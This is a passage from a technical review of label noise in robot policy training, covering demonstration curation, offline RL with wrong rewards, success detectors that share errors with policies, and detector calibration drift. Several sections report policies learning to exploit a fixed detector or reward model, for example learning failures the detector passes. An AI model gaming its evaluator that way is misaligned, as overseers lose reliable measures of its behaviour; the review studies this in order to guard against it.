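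2. Run it 25 times on a real robot or 100 times in simulation, and score each run 1 for success or −1 for failure.
3. For each demonstration, estimate how giving it slightly more weight in training would change the probability of the actions in those runs.
4. Add up these effects, multiplying each by its run's score. A demonstration that made the actions in failed runs more likely gets a low total.
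5. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest totals and retrain.

The same totals can also be used to choose which new demonstrations to add.

| Task | Problem in the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transport, simulated | Mixed quality | Better than the published diffusion policy with less than a third of the 300 demonstrations |
| Lift, simulated | Mixed quality | About 15% of the data was enough |
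| Square, simulated | Mixed quality | Removing almost any demonstration lowered success |
| Tying a rope, real | Mixed quality | Success rate improved by 38% |
| Tucking a bin under a shelf, real | Two thirds of the demonstrations used a method that failed in the test | From 0% to 84–88% |
| Pulling out a book, real | The background color predicted which motion to use | From 44% to 84% |

The Transport result comes from a version of CUPID that also uses a measure of demonstration quality. Each real-robot success rate comes from 25 trials, so it could easily be off by 15 points or more.

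The three simulated tasks show why the tolerable error rate can't be the same for every fleet. Agia and colleagues suggest that poor demonstrations may do more harm when a task needs precision. A strict filter would help on Transport and hurt on Square, even though both datasets mix good and poor demonstrations.

Judging demonstrations by how good they look can also go wrong. The data DemInf chose rated highest on RoboMimic's quality labels, but policies trained on CUPID's choices did as well or better. In the bin task, people either slid the bin or picked it up and moved it. Agia and colleagues changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked, but DemInf still favored the sliding demonstrations because they were more consistent. Demo-SCORE couldn't be used because it needs some successful runs and the first policy had none.

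Choosing better data also improved π0, a pretrained VLA, even though Agia and colleagues had picked the data using a smaller policy. Bad examples evidently still worsened π0's performance despite its pretraining.

All the demonstrations in these experiments completed their task, so the results measure tolerance for clumsy or unreliable successes but not for false successes, which are probably worse because they show the robot how to fail. CUPID also relies on correct outcome labels for the policy's runs. If a detector labels every jammed peg as a success, CUPID will favor the demonstrations that lead to jams.

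### Good policies from wrong rewards

Offline reinforcement learning can sometimes tolerate rewards that are completely wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies with five methods. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. Many of the policies still did well, and a few did better than policies trained with the true reward.

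Li and colleagues' explanation starts with the pessimism of offline methods, which usually give low values to actions that lead outside the recorded data because the outcomes there are unknown. The policy therefore tries to stay in familiar situations for as long as possible, which they call a survival instinct. If staying in familiar situations usually means doing the task well, the policy can learn the task from almost any reward.

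A grid in which a robot should reach a key and avoid lava illustrates this. Recordings stop early when the robot touches lava and otherwise continue to a time limit. The robot can stay at the key forever, so the longest recordings end there. A pessimistic method treats the early endings as dangerous and, with each of the three wrong rewards, learns to go to the key, while plain imitation of the same recordings fails to learn this.

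The effect depends heavily on the data:

- In one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, the recordings stop when it falls, so longer recordings have higher scores. The two most pessimistic methods did well with wrong rewards.
- Other recordings of the same robot came from many different policies, which gave it more ways to stay within the data without doing well. Policies trained with wrong rewards generally did worse there than policies trained with the true reward.
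- For a simulated running robot, every recording was 1,000 steps long. With wrong rewards, the policies mostly did no better than imitation.

Li and colleagues also tested 15 simulated manipulation tasks. Each dataset had 10 recordings from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with random noise added to its actions. Failed attempts ran until a time limit, and successful ones ended with a signal that the task was complete. When trained with wrong rewards, the two most pessimistic methods usually matched or beat imitation. They did worse on a few tasks, such as opening a drawer, but often did worse on those with the true reward too.

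Some fleets have data of this kind, for example when operators cut bad episodes short by stopping the robot before it crashes. But operators don't cut an episode short for a jammed peg they haven't noticed, so staying close to the data doesn't prevent jams. Li and colleagues warn that data can also be biased against the behavior the user wants, and then even correct rewards may not produce it.

They recommend training with wrong rewards as a control and measuring the data's bias as

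best possible result / (best possible result − worst result with wrong rewards).

If the best possible success rate is 90% and the worst wrong-reward policy reaches 60%, the score is 3. If the worst policy reaches only 10%, the score is about 1.1. A fleet operator can run the same kind of test by training a policy with shuffled outcome labels. If that policy performs as well as the one trained with the detector's labels, the improvement came from the recordings, and the experiment hasn't shown that the detector works.

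### Which part of the data is wrong

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, compared errors in different parts of the data. They used recordings of three simulated robots that walked, hopped or ran. In separate tests, they added random noise to the observations, actions, rewards or next states in 30% of the recorded steps. The table gives averages over the three robots, calculated from their results. A score of 0 matches random behavior and 100 matches an expert.

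| Method | Observations | Actions | Rewards | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 |
| CQL | 23.7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 9.9 |
| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 |
| RIQL | 39.4 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 57.6 |

Plain imitation lost only 0.4% of its score to the noise, but its score was already low. IQL learns values and then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high advantage. A wrong value can change how strongly IQL copies an action, but it can't lead the policy to an action that isn't in the data. Yang and colleagues think this is the main reason IQL was more robust than most other methods. By the same reasoning, RECAP might be more robust to wrong labels than a method that follows the critic's gradient to new actions, but Yang and colleagues tested neither.

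Wrong next states did the most damage to IQL because they sometimes produced extreme value targets. RIQL, Yang and colleagues' improved version of IQL, limits the influence of extreme errors with a Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones. It also normalizes the observations and uses a cautious estimate from several value models.

Reversing the sign of 30% of the rewards hardly changed IQL's average, which was 57.8 versus 59.1 with random reward noise. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) used an especially harsh form of reward corruption because earlier work had found that small changes to rewards often make little difference.

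These results are probably too optimistic for outcome labels. The simulated robots get a reward at every step, so errors can partly cancel out over hundreds of steps. A fleet may have only one outcome label per episode, so errors can't cancel out within an episode. A wrong instruction is also more like a corrupted observation than a corrupted reward, because the instruction is part of the policy's input.

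Even a low error rate per label can spoil many episodes if each episode needs several labels. *RM-VLM* (2026) uses a reward machine, which tracks progress through a task from a series of yes-or-no labels. On one set of tasks, randomly flipping 0.5%, 2% and 5% of the labels put the reward machine in the wrong state in 15%, 46% and 75% of episodes, respectively. If an episode has 10 subtask labels and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of episodes will contain at least one error.

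Deleting corrupted data doesn't always restore a learner's performance. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, corrupted the recorded states of simulated robots and then removed exactly the corrupted steps. The offline methods they tested didn't fully recover, especially when only 10% of the dataset was available. Removing steps left gaps in the recordings, and methods that learn from whole sequences stopped working. A wrong outcome label leaves the recording intact, so fleet operators can correct the label and keep the episode.

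### Evidence from language models

The most relevant experiment would be to train a VLA repeatedly on outcome labels with known error rates, but nobody seems to have published one. The closest tests use language models that solve problems with known answers, and their results conflict.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes experiments that replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Performance usually stayed close to normal with up to 30% wrong answers. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on math and science problems. On graph problems their performance fell at 50%, as it did for Llama models. Models that reached a high training score faster were generally less tolerant of wrong answers, possibly because they were memorizing them.

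*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports much more harm. On difficult competition math, models trained on noisy data began to collapse after 400 steps, while a model trained on clean data kept improving. Five training methods meant to improve on GRPO did no better than GRPO on the noisy data.

Robots may also tolerate less label error than language models. A wrong answer key can reward a language model only if the model produces that wrong answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label active if the model produces that answer and inactive if it doesn't. When a detector mislabels a robot's failed attempt as a success, the robot has already produced the behavior, so every false success from the robot's own attempts is active.

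### When a detector ends a subtask too early

In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors to a success detector. In their system, a VLM planner gives a VLA one short command at a time, such as "put the banana in the bowl", and chooses the next command when the detector reports that the current one is complete. The detector doesn't label training data, so its errors affect only the current attempt.

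In tests on a simulated two-armed robot, the detector could use information from the simulator to be as accurate as possible. On long tasks, the system succeeded 57.4% of the time with this detector and 52.4% of the time when the planner instead took over again every eight seconds.

Hu and colleagues then gave the detector false-positive rates of 10%, 30% and 50% and, in separate tests, the same rates of missed successes. Error rates of 10% did no harm and seemed to help slightly. Higher false-positive rates hurt performance badly, probably because the planner moved on before the robot had finished. Missed successes did only moderate harm.

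Repeated checks help explain the difference. Suppose the detector checks five times before the robot finishes a command. The chance of ending the command too early is 41% with a false-positive rate of 10% per check, and 83% with a rate of 30%. A planner that looks at the scene again can repeat the command, which may be why the lowest error rate did no harm. Repeated checks make missed successes less harmful, because the detector can catch at the next check what it missed at the last. Even if it misses half of all successes, the chance of missing three times in a row is only one in eight.

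That last calculation assumes the errors are independent, as they were in the experiment. Hu and colleagues point out that a real detector may keep making the same mistake. If the gripper blocks the camera's view of the banana, the detector may miss the success at every check until the robot moves. The command could then continue for a long time, and they found in other tests that long commands can cause tasks to run out of time.

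A training episode usually gets only one final label, with no second check, so the 10% result isn't a safe limit for training labels.

### Measuring tolerance on a fleet's own data

A team can measure how much error its own training method tolerates if people have labeled enough episodes to train a policy:

1. Make copies of the dataset and change 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the failure labels to successes.
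2. Make another set of copies with the same percentages of success labels changed to failures.
3. Train policies on the original and on every copy, using at least three random seeds for each.
4. Have people judge the policies' attempts from the same set of starting positions.
5. Plot the true success rate against the error rate, with one curve for each kind of error.

Li and colleagues recommend using a copy of the data with shuffled labels as a control. If success stays high even after training on that copy, a flat curve of success against label error shows that the policy hardly needs the labels on this data.

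With the control, the plan has 10 datasets and 30 training runs. At 200 GPU hours per run, the average for a round of RECAP, the runs would take 6,000 GPU hours. A smaller policy would need much less compute, but it may not tolerate label errors equally well. The team also needs about 120 trials per dataset, or 1,200 in total, to measure a difference between two success rates near 80% to within 10 points. If that is too much, the team could start with the original dataset, the 20% copies and the control.

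The curves will probably be too optimistic, because random flips spread the errors evenly across the failures. Most jams are then still labeled correctly, and those labels outweigh the few wrong ones, as in the peg example. A real detector may label nearly every jam a success. Luo and colleagues measured a systematic error of this kind in the drawer task.

To see how much the pattern of errors matters, the team can train one policy on each of two copies of the dataset that have the same number of wrong labels. In the shirt-folding example, one copy would have success labels on 800 randomly chosen failures, and the other on 800 of the 1,000 collar-down folds. If the second policy folds more shirts with the collar down than the first, the training method is sensitive to that mistake. The team can repeat this for other failures it suspects the detector might pass.

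A similar approach exists for rewards based on human preferences. Wan and colleagues describe B-Pref, a benchmark that replaces people with simulated teachers that make controlled kinds of mistakes.

The most useful comparison is between a policy trained on the real detector's labels and one trained on the same episodes with labels flipped at random at the detector's measured error rates. If the first policy does clearly worse, the detector's errors are probably systematic. The comparison should run for at least two rounds, because a policy that has learned to jam pegs will produce more jams for the detector to mislabel in the next round.

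## When the labeler and the policy make the same mistakes

A VLA and the success detector that labels its episodes may start from the same pretrained VLM or learn from the same robot recordings. If that training left both unable to tell two similar boxes apart, the policy will sometimes pick the wrong box and the detector will label the episode a success, mislabeling the kind of episode that should have corrected the policy.

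### Which systems share a model

Amin and colleagues built their policy on Gemma 3, an open VLM from Google, and started their value function from a smaller Gemma 3 model. People labeled the outcomes. *MotorMind* (2026) describes a robot controlled by a general VLM that also judges whether each subgoal is complete. *MolmoAct2* (2026) presents a VLA based on Molmo2-ER, the VLM Molmo2 with extra training in spatial skills. Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, tested that VLA in simulation and used Molmo2 as one of several detectors.

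| Work | Policy starts from | Value model starts from | Success detector starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 670 million parameters | People |
| *MotorMind* | A general VLM | The same VLM, which judges progress | The same VLM |
| Guru and colleagues, testing MolmoAct2 | Molmo2-ER, from Molmo2 | None used | Molmo2, and separately Gemini, Qwen and GPT models |
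| Luo and colleagues | A diffusion policy for one task, not a VLA | Not stated | Robometer, or RoboReward-8B (from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct) |
| Chen | No policy | None | JEV-27B-VL, with a Qwen architecture but no verified origin |

In two rows, the policy and the detector come from the same model family, but neither system trains its policy on the detector's labels. A fleet that replaces human labels with a VLM's could easily end up with a policy and a labeler from the same family, because a few families supply both. Three of the five purpose-built detectors in *FailBench* started from Qwen models.

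Models with different backbones can still make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same data. All the learned policies that Guru and colleagues tested had been fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, and Chen trained RoboJev-27B partly on 4,144 successful DROID episodes. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol labeled part of RoboJev-27B's training data, and Claude Opus 5.5 could veto their labels on episodes it had also judged. GPT-6 Astra's labels are therefore not a fully independent check on RoboJev-27B's.

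If the policy and the value function both miss the same distinction, training can suffer even when people label every outcome correctly. Suppose a robot has to fetch a red cup and sometimes takes a blue one. If the value function can't distinguish the cups, it predicts the same value after either grasp, and both grasps get the same advantage. With a one-second lookahead like RECAP's, the penalty for failure falls on the last second of the episode instead of on the grasp. Training on correct outcomes should eventually teach the value function to distinguish the cups, as long as the images show the difference.

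### Why a benchmark score can hide the problem

Suppose a policy picks the wrong object in 1,000 of 10,000 episodes, and the detector misses 20% of wrong-object failures on average. If the two models' errors are independent, the detector produces 200 false successes (2% of all episodes). If the detector shares the policy's mistakes and misses 70% of this policy's wrong-object failures, it produces 700 (7%).

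The detector's benchmark score is the same in both cases, because it comes mostly from other robots' failures. The problem could go unnoticed even if the benchmark included this policy's failures. Suppose the benchmark contains 1,000 wrong-object failures, 50 of them from this policy. If the detector misses 35 of those 50 and 165 of the other 950, its overall miss rate is still 20%.

The difference matters a lot for filtered imitation. Suppose the detector passes 5,700 of the fleet's 6,000 successful episodes and rejects all 3,000 failures that don't involve the wrong object. With independent errors, wrong-object failures make up 3.4% of the episodes that pass, so a policy that copies those episodes would make this mistake about a third as often as before. With the 70% miss rate, they make up 10.9%, slightly more than the 10% the policy started with.

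Errors can also coincide because some scenes are hard for every model. Let p be the chance that the policy picks the wrong object in a given scene, and m the chance that the detector would miss it. Across all scenes,

share of false successes = (average p × average m) + covariance of p and m.

The covariance is positive if the policy's chance of error and the detector's chance of missing that error tend to be high in the same scenes. For example, suppose 10% of scenes contain confusingly similar objects. The policy picks the wrong object in 55% of those scenes and 5% of the others, and the detector's miss rates are 65% and 15%. The average rates across all scenes are still 10% and 20%, but the share of false successes is 4.25%, instead of the 2% it would be if the errors were independent. This can happen even if the detector and the policy don't share a backbone, or come from different model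 families, as long as both are less accurate in the same scenes.

### How much detectors' errors overlap

Navasardyan and colleagues measured overlap between the detectors in *FailBench* as

overlap = attempts that both got wrong / attempts that at least one got wrong.

A value of 1 means that two detectors made exactly the same errors, and 0 means that they shared none. The mean over all 78 pairs was 0.28.

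That number is hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. If two detectors each have an error rate of e and their errors are independent, the expected overlap is e / (2 − e). The 13 detectors had an average balanced accuracy of about 0.61 on the pooled attempts. An error rate of 39% gives an expected overlap of 0.24, only slightly below the measured mean. However, the mean combines very different pairs. The last column below is a rough calculation from each detector's pooled accuracy.

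| Pair | Relationship | Measured overlap | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o | Different developers | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma-4-31B | Same developer | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B | Same family | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| RoboReward-8B, ViFailback-8B | Same base model | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| RoboFAC-7B, ViFailback-8B | Both from Qwen models | 0.82 | 0.30 |
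| RoboReward-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B | Two versions of the same model | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| RoboFAC-7B, Qwen3-VL-2B | Both from Qwen models | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The errors of related models often overlap more than chance would predict, but so do those of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, which are unrelated. The highest overlap is between RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, which answer "failure" to almost everything and so mislabel nearly the same successes. Navasardyan and colleagues attribute this to a shared bias rather than shared perception. The lowest overlap in the table is probably between a model that answers mostly "failure" and one that answers mostly "success".

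RoboReward-8B is the best example of how models with a common origin can make different errors. It was trained from the instruction-following version of Qwen3-VL-8B, but its errors overlap with those of the reasoning version no more than expected by chance. Its training seems to have changed which attempts it gets wrong.

Excluding RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, all 11 remaining detectors were wrong on the same 59 attempts. If their errors were independent, the expected number of such attempts would be well below one. These attempts may be hard for any model that relies on video, but some may have wrong labels, since the team inspected only about a quarter of the benchmark by hand.

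Shared errors also limit the benefit of voting. A majority vote of the three strongest detectors scored 0.78, and the best one alone scored 0.76. Three detectors with the same individual scores but independent errors would reach about 0.83. On contact-rich assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. Voting also roughly triples the cost, which is a lot for a fleet to pay for such a small gain.

These overlaps count false successes and missed successes together, though missed successes matter less for filtered imitation. They also compare detectors with each other, so they don't measure how often a detector misses a particular policy's mistakes.

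### Evidence from language models

Studies outside robotics have measured shared errors on a much larger scale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

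On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. Choosing a detector from another company may therefore help less than a team expects, especially if both models are accurate. Public information about how models are related can also be incomplete. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

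Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model, the judge, supplies the answer key for grading another. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly related models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than itself. They recommend measuring the error separately for each pair of model and judge, using correct answers from another source.

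Their measure of agreement doesn't work for success labels, because when the only options are "success" and "failure", two detectors that are both wrong always agree. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces CAPA, which compares two models' rate of agreement with the rate expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Zero means the models agree no more than independent models would, and positive values mean they make similar mistakes. For yes-or-no labels without probabilities, CAPA equals Cohen's kappa calculated on whether each detector was right. From the figures above, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B would score about 0.23.

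*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were even more strongly linked, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But two forecasters who always say 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would miss each outcome by the same amount in the same direction. The correlations therefore partly reflect how unpredictable the events were, and are weaker evidence of shared blind spots than the multiple-choice results.

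### The closest test on robots

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of how often a VLA and a detector with the same backbone fail on the same episodes. The results from Guru and colleagues come closest, although they didn't design their study to test this. They hand-labeled about 200 simulated episodes from each of three policies, all on the task of picking an object out of clutter. Each detector then classified each episode as a success, no grasp attempt, wrong object, collision with clutter, or a failed grasp of the right object.

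| Detector | Accuracy on π0.5 | Accuracy on DreamZero | Accuracy on MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 | 27.9% | 37.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 46.6% | 63.1% | 43.8% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 50.5% | 51.0% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 44.6% | 46.1% | 44.8% |

Molmo2 was least accurate on MolmoAct2, a policy derived from it, where it did no better than guessing among five answers. That fits the concern that related models make the same mistakes, but the comparison with other detectors is inconclusive. Molmo2 was 18 points less accurate on MolmoAct2 than on DreamZero, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was two points more accurate, which suggests a problem specific to related models. But Gemini 3.1 was 19 points less accurate on MolmoAct2, and it has no known connection to that policy. The scores also cover all five outcomes, so they don't show how often Molmo2 labeled MolmoAct2's failures as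 successes.

In 38 of 1,000 cluttered scenes, all three policies succeeded. If their results had been independent, the expected number would have been only 5.5. Guru and colleagues suspect that the policies' shared fine-tuning data explains the overlap. In a sample of 396 DROID episodes, only about 17% had four or more objects close to the target. But a planning system that isn't a learned policy also did worse in clutter, so the difficulty of the scenes probably accounts for part of the pattern.

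Training can also teach a policy to fail in ways the detector misses. Luo and colleagues found in a drawer study that Robometer ranked wrong-object failures above successes. The starting policy in that study had already trained against RoboReward-8B and on Robometer's scores. The drawer layout also differed from the one in their main study, so the earlier training may not fully explain the result. Still, choosing a detector from another family wouldn't prevent this problem, because a policy can learn which failures any fixed detector passes.

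### What can separate the errors

Fine-tuning can make related models err differently, as it seems to have done with RoboReward-8B. Molmo2-ER scored an average of 17 points higher than Molmo2 on 13 tests of spatial and physical reasoning, so the two must get different questions wrong. A single model's accuracy can also differ between jobs. In *MotorMind*'s tests, Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 scored 18.75% at choosing the next action and 50% at judging whether a subgoal was complete. These were separate tests, so they don't show whether it would make both kinds of mistake in the same scene.

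The detector's task is also easier in one respect, because its input includes the end of the attempt. A policy may reach for the wrong box while the gripper hides the box's label, but the label may be visible once the box is on the table. The end alone isn't always enough, though. On unfamiliar robots, RoboJev-27B's AUROC was 0.776 when Chen gave it only the final frame, compared with 0.890 for the standard input of ten frames plus any final views from other cameras.

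Extra cameras help only if the detector uses them properly. In one *FailBench* attempt, one camera made it look as if the grapes were in the gripper, but two others clearly showed them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B received all three views but labeled the attempt a success.

Giving the detector information that the policy never had may help more. Guru and colleagues gave each detector a picture with the target object boxed in red, plus a close-up of the object. Gemini 3.1 labeled only 10 of 157 wrong-object episodes as successes, but it also labeled as successes 74 of the 159 episodes in which the robot touched the right object but failed to grasp it. They didn't run the detectors without the box, so its effect is unknown, and their wrong-object category included episodes in which the robot merely touched another object. Fleet operators could similarly give the detector a product photo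 or the target's known position.

### Testing a detector on the fleet's own failures

A team can compare the detector's miss rate on its own policy's failures with its miss rate on an unrelated policy's:

1. Choose a second policy with a different backbone and, if possible, different robot data.
2. Run both policies from the same starting scenes with the same instructions.
3. Have people label the outcomes and the type of each failure.
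4. Compare how often the detector passes failures of the same type from each policy.

Steps 2 and 4 matter because one policy might otherwise have harder scenes or a larger share of silent failures. Suppose the detector passes 70 of 100 wrong-object failures from the fleet's policy and 20 of 100 from the other. The difference is 50 percentage points, give or take 12, so the detector is clearly a poor choice for the fleet's policy. If it passes 70 and 65, it is bad at detecting wrong-object failures in general, and the team needs better evidence more than a different backbone.

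The unrelated policy might make more obvious mistakes. A second detector from another family helps to check this. If both detectors do much worse on the fleet's policy, its failures are probably just harder to see. If only the related detector does much worse, shared errors are the more likely explanation. The team should repeat the comparison after training, since the new policy may have shifted toward failures that the detector marks as successes.

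A check that doesn't use images is the most promising way to avoid shared mistakes. For a grocery robot, a scale under the bin could compare the item's weight with that of the product named in the instruction. Suppose the scale misses 30% of wrong items because many products weigh about the same, and its errors are independent of the VLM's. If an episode must pass both checks, false successes fall from 7% of all episodes to 2.1%. If the scale were replaced with a second VLM that misses only 20% of wrong items on a benchmark, but 90% of those the first VLM missed, false successes would fall only to 6.3%.

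The right sensor for checking a label depends on the mistake it needs to catch. A scale can't distinguish a red cup from a blue one of the same weight. Force readings could show whether a peg reached the end of its socket, and a barcode reader could identify a product. The sensor should also be separate from the policy's inputs, because if the policy and the check both rely on the same badly calibrated gripper, they can make the same mistake.

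## Keeping the detector calibrated from round to round

A success detector is calibrated if its scores match how often attempts succeed. About 80% of the episodes it scores at 0.8 should be successes. If a detector outputs only yes or no, a team can instead measure its sensitivity and false-positive rate and use them to interpret its labels. Every round of training changes the policy, so these measurements can go out of date even if the detector stays the same.

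### Three causes of drift

The simplest cause is a change in the success rate. Suppose a team calibrates the detector while the policy succeeds 60% of the time, and the policy then improves to 90%. If successes and failures each look the same as before, the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) change by the same factor at every score:

new odds = old odds × (0.90 / 0.10) / (0.60 / 0.40) = 6 × old odds.

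A score of 0.8 used to mean 4-to-1 odds of success, and now means 24-to-1, or a 96% chance. An episode with a score of 0.4 now has an 80% chance of being a success, but a threshold of 0.5 still rejects it.

The mix of remaining failures can also change. In the shirt-folding example, a quarter of the failures were collar-down folds, and the detector passed 80% of those and no other failures, for a false-positive rate of 20%. If later training leaves only 1,000 failures, 625 of them collar-down, the false-positive rate rises to 50%, even though the detector still passes the same share of each kind of failure. Filtered imitation tends to shift the mix this way because the policy is trained to copy the failures that pass.

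Finally, the cameras, objects or sites may change. RoboJev-27B's probabilities, for example, were much less reliable on unfamiliar robots. A bumped camera can hide the collar at one station without affecting the others, so the fleet average may barely change.

### The running example at 90% success

The fleet again collects 10,000 episodes, but 9,000 of them now succeed. The detector's sensitivity is still 0.95.

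| | False-positive rate still 0.20 | False-positive rate now 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| False successes | 200 | 500 |
| Missed successes | 450 | 450 |
| Failures caught | 800 | 500 |
| False share | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Labeled failures that really succeeded | 36% | 47% |
| Measured success rate | 87.5% | 90.5% |

If the false-positive rate has not changed, the labels are better for filtered imitation than they were at 60% success, when 12.3% of the labeled successes were failures. They are worse for any method that learns from failures, because more than a third of the labeled failures are successes. If the failures have become subtler, both the success and failure labels are less reliable, and nearly half of the labeled failures are successes.

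The measured success rate gives no warning of this. It is closer to the truth in the right-hand column, where the labels are worse, because the 500 false successes almost cancel out the 450 missed ones. A dashboard shows only the total number of episodes that passed, and many combinations of policy and detector give the same total. With a sensitivity of 0.95, each of these produces a reading of 90.5%:

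| True success rate | False-positive rate | False share |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.20 | 1.3% |
| 90% | 0.50 | 5.5% |
| 85% | 0.65 | 10.8% |

A team that corrected the reading with its old error rates would conclude that the policy succeeds 94% of the time. Plotting the detector's scores can help after a camera moves, because many scores may shift at once. It helps much less with collar-down folds that score like correct ones, because the plot barely changes when one replaces the other.

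### Detectors under changed conditions

Some of the best evidence on calibration comes from detectors that predict failure while the robot is still working. Auto-labelers judge finished episodes instead, but both have to cope with new scenes and policies. Navasardyan and colleagues call calibration under such changes the open problem for failure predictors, which lose accuracy with clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions.

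In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make a failure detector called SAFE more robust. SAFE is a small network that reads a VLA's internal activations at each step and estimates the risk of failure. The researchers added distracting objects to scenes or reworded the instructions, ran the VLA again, and recorded whether it succeeded. They then used the new episodes to reset the detector's thresholds, retrain its network, or both. The real-world tests included new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and changed starting positions.

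The table gives F1 scores averaged over a range of thresholds. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught.

| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Thresholds reset | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Network retrained | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
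| Always predicting failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Retraining the network raised F1 more than resetting the thresholds did, though the ranking is less consistent on the paper's other measure. On the real robot with π0, no version beat always predicting failure at any threshold tested. Always predicting failure gets a high F1 when most attempts fail, but the result is still poor. The comparison covers only changed conditions, so it measures how much the remedies help but not how much the changes reduced accuracy.

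More variety in the new episodes didn't always help. When Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled many other kinds of changes, the detector generally did worse than with distracting objects and paraphrases alone. Fleet operators may therefore do better to collect labels in the conditions their robots meet than to add every variation they can think of.

In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained their detector on one policy's episodes and tested it on another's, using a real arm that arranged objects on a table. The detector uses a world model, which predicts what will happen after the robot's next actions. The scores below are AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

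| Detector trained on | Tested on π0.5 | Tested on ACT |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| ACT | 0.56 | 0.93 |

The detector trained on ACT, a simpler policy, performed close to chance on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 recovers from mistakes in ways that ACT does not. If the task is to pick up a toy lion and then a banana, π0.5 may miss the lion, pick up the banana and come back for the lion. A detector trained only on ACT's episodes may label this a failure.

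Retraining a policy usually changes it less than replacing it with a different one, so the drop from one round to the next should be smaller. But when a fleet's policy learns to recover, the detector could still reject the new behavior, and filtered imitation would then remove it from the training data.

### Following one detector over several rounds

No published robot study seems to measure the same detector's error rates round after round. The closest studies track the policy or don't check the detector separately.

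Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their detector on human labels from the first of two training rounds and kept it for the second. Mean success on the real robot rose from 46% to 74% after the first round and 87% after the second. The 40 attempts they labeled by hand aren't split by round, so they don't show whether the detector got worse. It may well have been good enough. If its error rates stayed the same, and imagined attempts succeeded about as often as real ones, the better policy alone would have cut the share of failures among attempts labeled as successes from about 22% in the first round to 8% in the second.

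*Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (2024) describes SOAR, which keeps its VLM judge frozen and retrains the policy only on episodes the judge marks as successful. Ghasemipour and colleagues also froze their detector, which is a copy of the model their policy starts from, so the policy moves away from the detector as training continues. They found that thresholding the predicted number of remaining steps was much more reliable than training the model to classify success directly, but that comparison doesn't test for drift.

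*AutoEval* (2025) uses a classifier fine-tuned from the VLM PaliGemma to evaluate policies without a person present. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, its developers compared the whole system's results with human evaluation but did not test the classifier separately.

Research on language models has gone further. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained a reward model over four rounds. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts, and a much larger reward model, standing in for human judges, chose the better of two answers to each. They then trained a new reward model on these choices and used it to train the policy.

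The reward models came closer to the simulated human judgments over the rounds, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some exploitation of the reward remained after the fourth. Training on all the labels from every round worked better than training on only the newest labels or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds.

Wolf and colleagues found it most reliable to restart from the original policy in each round. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it exploited the reward model in the second round and did not recover, even though they later retrained the reward model.

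These results support pooling human labels and keeping old copies of the policy. They are weaker evidence about how quickly a robot detector drifts, because the experiments used simulated judges, small models, and text tasks, which can't show the effect of a camera moving.

### Freezing, resetting or retraining

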